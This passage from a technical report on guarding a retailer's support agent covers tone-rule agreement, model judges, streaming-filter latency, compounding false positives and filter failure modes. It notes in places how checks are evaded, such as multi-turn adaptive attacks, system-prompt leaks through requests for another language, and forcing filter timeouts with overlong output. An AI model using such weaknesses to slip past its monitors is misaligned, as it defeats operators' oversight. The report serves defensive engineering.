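Suppose two employees read 100 replies, each marks 20 as pushy, and they give the same verdict on 84. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Despite the 84% agreement, both employees marked only 12 of the 28 replies that at least one of them marked. If the retailer used one employee's labels as the truth, the other's recall and precision would both be 60%, and we shouldn't expect a guard to do much better.

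Varshney and colleagues measured agreement on company rules in general. On a small sample of difficult conversations, two experienced annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73, while the model judge agreed with the humans at only 0.51. Tone is probably harder to judge than the average rule in that sample, because the researchers kept only prohibitions that a reader can verify from the conversation.

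Hoover and colleagues included tone and brand consistency among their categories, but their agreement figures cover all kinds of rules together.

#### Tone rules with visible signs

Some tone rules can avoid the problem by naming what the reader should see. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, tested seven rules meant to make a coding assistant sound like a tool rather than a colleague. Among other things, they forbid the first person, expressions of emotion and greetings, and most include an example of what to write. Miller ran 780 two-turn conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, half of them with the rules in the system prompt, and used 82 patterns to count telltale words and phrases. The count was 1,233 without the rules and 33 with them.

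A model can follow tone rules very well when they are this specific. With the rules, 93.1% of conversations had no violations, and some of those flagged in the rest were false alarms. For instance, the patterns flagged "could be shorter" as hedging, although the phrase described a piece of code. The replies were also 49% shorter, but Miller didn't check whether they had lost anything useful.

A retailer that wants almost the opposite style can use the same method. "Be warm but never pushy" could become three rules: use the customer's name once, acknowledge the problem before offering a solution, and don't mention a product the customer hasn't asked about. A guard can apply these more consistently than the original sentence, and a program can check the first. But a reply can satisfy all three and still sound cold.

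#### Consistency of model judges

Model judges can disagree about the same replies as much as people do, and a judge may not be applying the rule at all. The audit *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a useful test that reverses the rule, keeps the conversation the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. A judge that approves "Great news!" both when the policy forbids cheerfulness and when it demands it is using some standard other than the policy. Results differed widely across the four judges in the audit. The researchers don't treat these results as a measure of how well each judge reads rules, because the direction of the rule was enough to predict the right answer in that test.

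The retailer can run this test on its own guard with a few dozen past replies. It can also submit each reply several times, and again with the rules in a different order. If the verdict on a reply keeps changing, the guard isn't reliable enough to block that reply.

#### Drift over long conversations

Varshney and colleagues' results suggest that a few extra turns do little by themselves to make an agent lose its assigned manner, which companies often worry will happen as a chat goes on. The table shows how often models clearly broke their policy.

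| Model | Single forbidden request | After two to four ordinary turns | Persistent, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |

The attacker planned up to seven turns, adapted to each reply and had five strategies for every rule. A single success counted as a failure of the model, so the results in the right-hand column look worse than those from one conversation would. Few customers behave like this, and all four models are old. For most of the models, ordinary conversation before the forbidden request made no difference.

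These rules prohibited content, though, and an agent could lose its manner of speaking more gradually. It may start to copy an angry customer's style, or apologise in every message until the apologies sound insincere. Miller's conversations had only two turns, and the paper lists longer sessions as untested.

Guards also have trouble with long conversations. On DynaBench, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell below 50% in conversations of more than six turns, while DynaGuard 8B stayed above 50% up to the maximum of 13 turns. For most tone rules, the retailer can avoid the problem by showing the guard only the draft and the last message or two. For rules that cover the whole conversation, such as the limit of one apology, the guard needs the full text or a running count.

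### What is missing for real brand guides

None of these benchmarks uses a real company's brand guide. Choi et al. invented eight organisations, and Varshney et al. and Zhang et al. used policies written by language models. Liu et al. labelled real conversations from one company, but the labels record whether a reply was wrong and don't cover its tone.

Real brand guides should be harder for a guard to apply than these policies. A guide for human writers may describe the brand's voice as "confident, playful and human", illustrate it with a few sample advertisements, and leave out refunds and late parcels. Two departments may have written different parts of it. The benchmark creators removed ambiguous and unverifiable rules before testing, but a company's guard has to work with such rules until somebody rewrites the guide. Published scores therefore probably overstate how well guards handle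 real brand rules, but nobody can say by how much without testing on them.

The retailer can gather its own evidence in a few days by having three employees independently label 300 past replies, one rule at a time, including some that customers complained about. It can give the guard the rules on which they mostly agree, and use the same labels to count how many good replies the guard flags. If the employees can't agree on a rule, they should rewrite it with examples and try again. If they still disagree, the guard can report possible violations of that rule to whoever maintains the agent's instructions, without changing what the customer receives.

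## Delay and false positives when several checks run on live replies

The retailer now has a search for its own keys, a personal-data detector, a system-prompt filter, a discount check and a guard model for tone. Each is acceptable by itself, but running them all on live replies makes the customer wait longer and makes it more likely that a good reply is blocked.

### Why a filter has to hold text back

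Most chat windows stream replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. The customer can start reading a long answer within a second instead of waiting for the end. But a filter can't recognise a secret until most or all of it has arrived, and by then the window has already shown the beginning of the secret.

Suppose an API key takes up 20 tokens, and the filter recognises it only when the twentieth arrives. To keep any part of the key off the screen, the program must still be holding the other 19. For a secret of $L$ tokens, the last $L-1$ tokens must always wait:

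1. The model writes a token, and the program adds it to a buffer.
2. The filter compares the last $L$ tokens with the secret.
3. If they match, the program empties the buffer and stops the reply.
4. If they don't match, the oldest of those $L$ tokens can't be the start of the secret, so the program displays it.

At 50 tokens per second, holding back 19 tokens delays the whole reply by 0.38 seconds, and the delay doesn't accumulate. If the secret is a known string, the program can reduce the delay by holding text only while the end of it matches the beginning of the secret. Ordinary sentences rarely look like the start of a random key, so most text would appear immediately.

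Other checks need more text. A name detector may need the rest of the sentence because it uses the words on both sides of a name. A check that the reply states the guarantee terms can't detect a violation until the reply ends, because the terms could still appear in the last line.

Many products check the stream in chunks. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, holding back a chunk delays its first word by four seconds, plus the time the check takes. The documentation's suggested sizes of 50 tokens for speed and 300 for safety would mean delays of one and six seconds.

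Each check also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that it covers sentences that cross the boundary. This helps the filter recognise a key split between two chunks, but by then the program has already sent the first part of the key. In a long reply, a 20-token key would cross a boundary about 9.5% of the time (19 of every 200 starting positions). The program can avoid sending part of such a key by also holding the last 19 tokens of each chunk until the next check.

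The retailer may not need to stream. If it caps replies at 80 words, the longest reply is roughly 110 tokens, which is shorter than one default NVIDIA chunk, and the model writes it in about two seconds. The retailer can show a typing indicator while it waits for the complete reply and runs every check on it.

Checking tool arguments adds to the wait, but it can't leave text half-displayed, because the surrounding program needs the complete arguments before it can run a call.

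### Showing text first and checking it later

The alternative is to show text immediately and stop the reply if a check fails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. By default, the Bedrock filter scans each chunk before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, the user gets the text without delay, and the filter blocks only what comes after it finds a violation. Bedrock doesn't support masking in this mode, presumably because it can't replace characters already sent. A retailer that switches to asynchronous mode for speed therefore loses masking, which AWS recommends for most personal data.

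Microsoft's *Content streaming* offers the same choice and also holds text back by default. In the asynchronous mode, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and Microsoft advises developers to have the application remove text it has already displayed. An 80-word reply has only about 450 characters, so the customer could see the whole reply before the warning arrives. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous mode for uses like internal development tools, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

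By default, NVIDIA's software sends each chunk before checking it. According to the diagram in its documentation, the buffer still fills to 200 tokens first, so the customer would wait four seconds for text that no filter has checked. An operator who turns on output checks and leaves the other settings alone therefore gets little of the protection that checking before sending would give, with most of the delay.

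Retracting text after display works badly for secrets, because a user can quickly copy a key and a script can record the stream. It also works badly for tone, because a customer will find the removal of a slightly pushy sentence stranger than the sentence itself. The retailer could instead check tone after display and only log the result.

A false alarm in the middle of a stream leaves the user with part of an answer or an error message. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes what seems to be an example. A forensic engineering firm's agent searched records of workplace accidents, and a violence filter aborted its replies when they described incidents with forklifts. This is one customer's account, but the failure is easy to understand because a factual description of an injury uses many of the same words as a description of violence.

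### Classifiers that judge each token

Some newer filters give a verdict after every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that reads the reply as the model writes it and labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe another that estimates how likely the reply so far is to be unsafe. It stops the reply if this probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row.

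These filters can run alongside the model. HaloGuard takes 22 to 24 milliseconds per step, whether it checks one reply or 64. The published figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token is an average over 64 simultaneous replies, and each reply still has to wait for the full step. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds, the filter would fall about half a second behind over 200 tokens.

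Judging text early creates a new kind of false alarm. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of a filter on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The filter stopped only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. Its first alarm on the harmful replies typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. It had learned to base its decisions mostly on the request, not the reply. In a later version, 37.4% of false alarms still came within the first three tokens.

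The retailer's filter could make the same mistake. If a customer asks about the agent's refund limit, the agent may decline to answer, but a filter that reacts to the question would cut off the refusal. Lenin and colleagues reduced false positives by 38% after training on pairs in which only the reply distinguished the harmful example from the harmless one. A retailer that trains its own filter could write similar pairs for its rules.

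Single-token verdicts also give each reply many chances to trigger a false alarm. When *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming filters, it counts a reply as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. Several systems therefore wait for more evidence before stopping a reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, let the operator choose how many flagged tokens it takes. Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't stop the reply.

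A filter that waits for three flagged tokens can't catch a one-word leak, such as "Yes" in answer to "Is the limit $50?" Whatever the rule, text between the start of a violation and the alarm reaches the screen unless the program holds it back. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious rules.

Li and colleagues' filter reached an F1 above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of a reply. A brand or leak filter would probably have to read further. Harmful words in their data were spread fairly evenly through the harmful replies, so the beginning was usually enough to identify one. In a support chat, the only bad sentence may come last, after five harmless ones about delivery times. All these filters were trained to detect harmful content, so the retailer would have to train one on its own rules.

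### How false alarms add up

If a check has a false positive rate of $f$, a legitimate reply passes it with probability $1-f$. It passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance that at least one of them stops it is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| What the program checks | Checks | False positive rate of each | Legitimate replies or runs disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, with five filters | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
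| One reply, in nine chunks | 9 | 1% | 8.6% |
| An agent's run with 20 texts | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |
| The same run, with five filters on each text | 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one filter check every 50 characters, which divides an 80-word reply into nine chunks. Smaller chunks reach the customer sooner but require more checks.

Real checks aren't independent, so their combined false-positive rate can be anywhere between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. For five filters that each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate replies, the combined rate ranges from 2%, if they all make their mistakes on the same replies, to 10%, if no two make a mistake on the same reply. The 9.6% from the formula is therefore close to the worst case.

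Some false alarms are likely to overlap. An order number that looks like a card number can set off both a pattern filter and a personal-data model, and it may appear in a tool argument, a memory note and the reply. Suppose that 1% of customers have such numbers, that every text in their runs contains one, and that the filter makes no other mistakes. The filter would still flag 1% of all texts, but it would disrupt only 1% of runs instead of 18%. But those customers would get a false alarm at every step and might never receive a usable answer, so the retailer should count false alarms per customer as well as per text.

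Overlap between filters also affects how many violations they miss. Suppose two independent filters look for the same kind of violation, and each has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. If either can stop a reply, together they catch 99% of violations and wrongly stop about 4% of legitimate replies. If both must agree, they catch 81% and wrongly stop 0.04%. Either arrangement helps much less when the filters make the same mistakes.

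A third option is to average the two scores and apply one threshold. Cunningham and colleagues did this with two pairs of filters, each set to stop 0.1% of ordinary chats. The pair whose scores were less similar missed fewer attacks. For the retailer, this suggests pairing a pattern filter with a trained model rather than with a second set of patterns.

### Setting thresholds on clean replies

The formula also gives the false positive rate each filter needs to meet a target. For five independent filters to wrongly stop no more than 1% of legitimate replies, each needs a rate of about 0.2%. For them to disrupt no more than 1% of runs that contain 20 texts, each needs a rate of about 0.01%.

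The retailer can set thresholds on its own traffic before any filter affects a customer:

1. Run the filter in shadow mode, where it scores live replies but doesn't change or stop them.
2. Have an employee read the highest-scoring replies and take out the real violations.
3. As with the subject filter, set the threshold so that only the permitted share of the remaining replies scores above it (20 of 10,000 for a limit of 0.2%).
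4. Test the threshold on replies from a later week.

The last step is necessary because the threshold fits the first sample better than it will fit new replies. The size of the second sample determines how low a false positive rate the test can support. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 clean replies is $(1-f)^{3000}$. For a rate of 0.1%, that chance is 5%, so a test with no false alarms supports an upper limit of about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no false alarms, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of replies. One false alarm in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

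Confirming a target of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 clean replies without a false alarm. The replies also have to be reasonably independent. If 2,000 of the 3,000 are the same stock sentence about delivery times, the test covers at most about 1,000 distinct replies.

A threshold set on other data may behave differently on the retailer's. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%. A redaction filter would instead flag more than expected, because the retailer's replies contain many long numbers.

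### False positives of deployed filters

Few companies publish false positive rates for output filters on live traffic, and the available figures mostly concern harmful content.

| Filter | What it read | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filter, 2026 version | Live traffic over one month | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's weapons filter, 2025 version | 5,000 live conversations | 0.38% more refusals |
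| Output filters of three cloud platforms | Replies to 1,000 harmless prompts on each | 0%, 0.2% and 0% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Safe replies from six tests of harmful content | 14.3% |

The top figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran the filter in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This figure includes correct alarms, so the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged is very unlikely to be higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the figure for the earlier version, which also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

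The cloud platforms' results come from *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team tested three unnamed platforms before March 10, 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. Even the 0.2% may be too high, because closer analysis found no clearly harmless reply among those blocked. The platforms' input filters did worse, blocking 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of the harmless prompts. Most of the prompts behind the 13.1% figure were maths questions.

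These output filters were tested on easy cases, since a model that receives a harmless prompt rarely writes anything that resembles harmful content. A redaction filter faces harder cases, because a correct reply about an order contains an address and several long numbers. The low false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence of how the retailer's own filters will perform.

HaloGuard's 14.3% is misleading in the other direction because the tests consist largely of replies on dangerous subjects, where safe and unsafe text look alike. Some of the apparent errors may also be labeling mistakes. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some errors counted under more than one cause.

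### Running cheap checks first

A cascade runs a cheap check on every reply and an expensive one only on the replies that the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $e$ of replies, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

In one of Cunningham and colleagues' cascades, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. Most of that went to the first check. They then replaced the first check with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed. The probe needs almost no extra compute and passed on 5.5% of live traffic, which reduced the system's compute use by a factor of about eight.

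The probe used as the first check flagged 5.5% of traffic, which would be intolerable if it blocked replies itself. It only triggered a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in a hundred of the cases the probe passed on. But the second check can't catch violations that the first one misses. If the first catches 99% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, the two together catch 94%. The first check should therefore have a low threshold.

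The retailer can't use a probe on a model it reaches through another company's API. It also can't use patterns to decide which replies need a name detector, because they missed every referee's name in Yashwant and colleagues' test. But name detection is fast enough to run on every reply. Their fast hybrid took under 17.1 milliseconds for 95% of texts, and a single processor core could handle about 74 texts per second.

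The guard model adds the most delay. The retailer could run it in fast mode on every reply and use the reasoning mode only on drafts that the fast mode flags. The discount check already works the same way, querying the order system only when a draft seems to contain a promise.

Stopping at the first alarm saves very little time by itself, because most replies are clean and a clean reply has to pass every check. Running the checks in parallel helps more, because the customer then waits only for the slowest one. NVIDIA's software supports parallel checks for streamed replies.

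### Retries after a block

When a filter returns a draft to the agent, the customer waits for another model call. The median call in Yashwant and colleagues' traces took 9.1 seconds, so one retry could double the wait, although a short support reply should take less time. The operator also pays for the discarded draft. Microsoft, for example, charges for the text a model wrote before the filter stopped it. Retries also require the program to hold back the whole draft, because it can't quietly replace a sentence the customer has already read.

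Whether a retry helps depends on what triggered the filter. If an odd phrase set off the tone filter, different wording will probably pass. If a filter flagged an order number as a card number, the next draft will contain the same number and fail again. The program can compare the flagged text in the two drafts and send the case to a person if that text is the same.

Each retry is also another chance for a violation to get through. Suppose the filter catches 95% of violations and the agent breaks the rule in every draft. A bad draft then gets through 5% of the time with one attempt and 14% of the time with three. Hoover and colleagues found that giving the agent an explanation makes it less likely to repeat the mistake, but the retailer should still allow only one or two retries.

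After that, the program needs a fallback. For a tone violation, it can send the last draft and log the problem. For personal data, it can mask the characters without involving the agent again. For a false promise, it can insert the approved text from the order system.

### When the filter itself fails

Filters can crash, time out or lose their connections. The operator has to decide in advance whether, when this happens, replies go out unchecked (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

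Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the reply goes through unfiltered with the usual success code, and the filter's results include an error message to show that the check didn't run. An application that looks only at the success code will treat the reply as checked, so the retailer's program should also look for the error message and apply its own rule for unchecked replies.

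A filter that fails closed blocks every reply while it is down, and the legitimate ones count as false positives. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which alone produces a false positive rate of 0.1% if traffic is even. Failing open lets replies through unchecked during those minutes, so the filter misses any it should have stopped. These misses may cluster if an attacker can cause the failure, for instance by getting the agent to write something too long to check in time.

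How the program should handle a failed filter depends on what the filter protects. If the search for known keys fails, the program should block the reply, because the search is simple and should almost never fail. If the tone guard times out, the program should send the reply anyway. If the name detector fails, the program can fall back on patterns and a comparison with the customer's own record. Memory notes and logs can wait in a queue until the filter recovers, since no customer is waiting for them.

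### Costs by goal

The figures in the table come from different tests, so readers can't use them to tell which goal has the best filters. The wording column uses results for company policies in general, because nobody seems to have published comparable figures for tone.

| | Personal data and credentials | Wording and tone | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to hold back | All but one token of a known key; the rest of the sentence for names | The whole reply | Four words for a five-word match; the whole reply for paraphrases |
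| Time per check | 13 ms for the fast hybrid | Another model call | Very little for literal matching |
| Violations caught | 84% of personal data in English support messages (Privacy Filter) | 72% of wrong replies (Claude Opus 4.7) | Five-word matching cut GPT-4.1 mini's leaks from 59% to 3%, but only to 48% when requests asked for another language |
| False alarms | More than half of the marked spans in the same test | 2.4% of right replies in the same test | 8% of legitimate requests for a substring check; none in 1,000 for planted credentials |
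| Harm from a false alarm | A missing number or a failed tool call | A slower or stilted reply | A lost or vaguer answer |
| After an alarm | Mask personal data, block credentials | Retry once, then send and log | Write a new reply from a dummy prompt |
| If the filter fails | Stop if the key search is down; otherwise use patterns | Send the reply | Send the reply, if the prompt contains no secrets |
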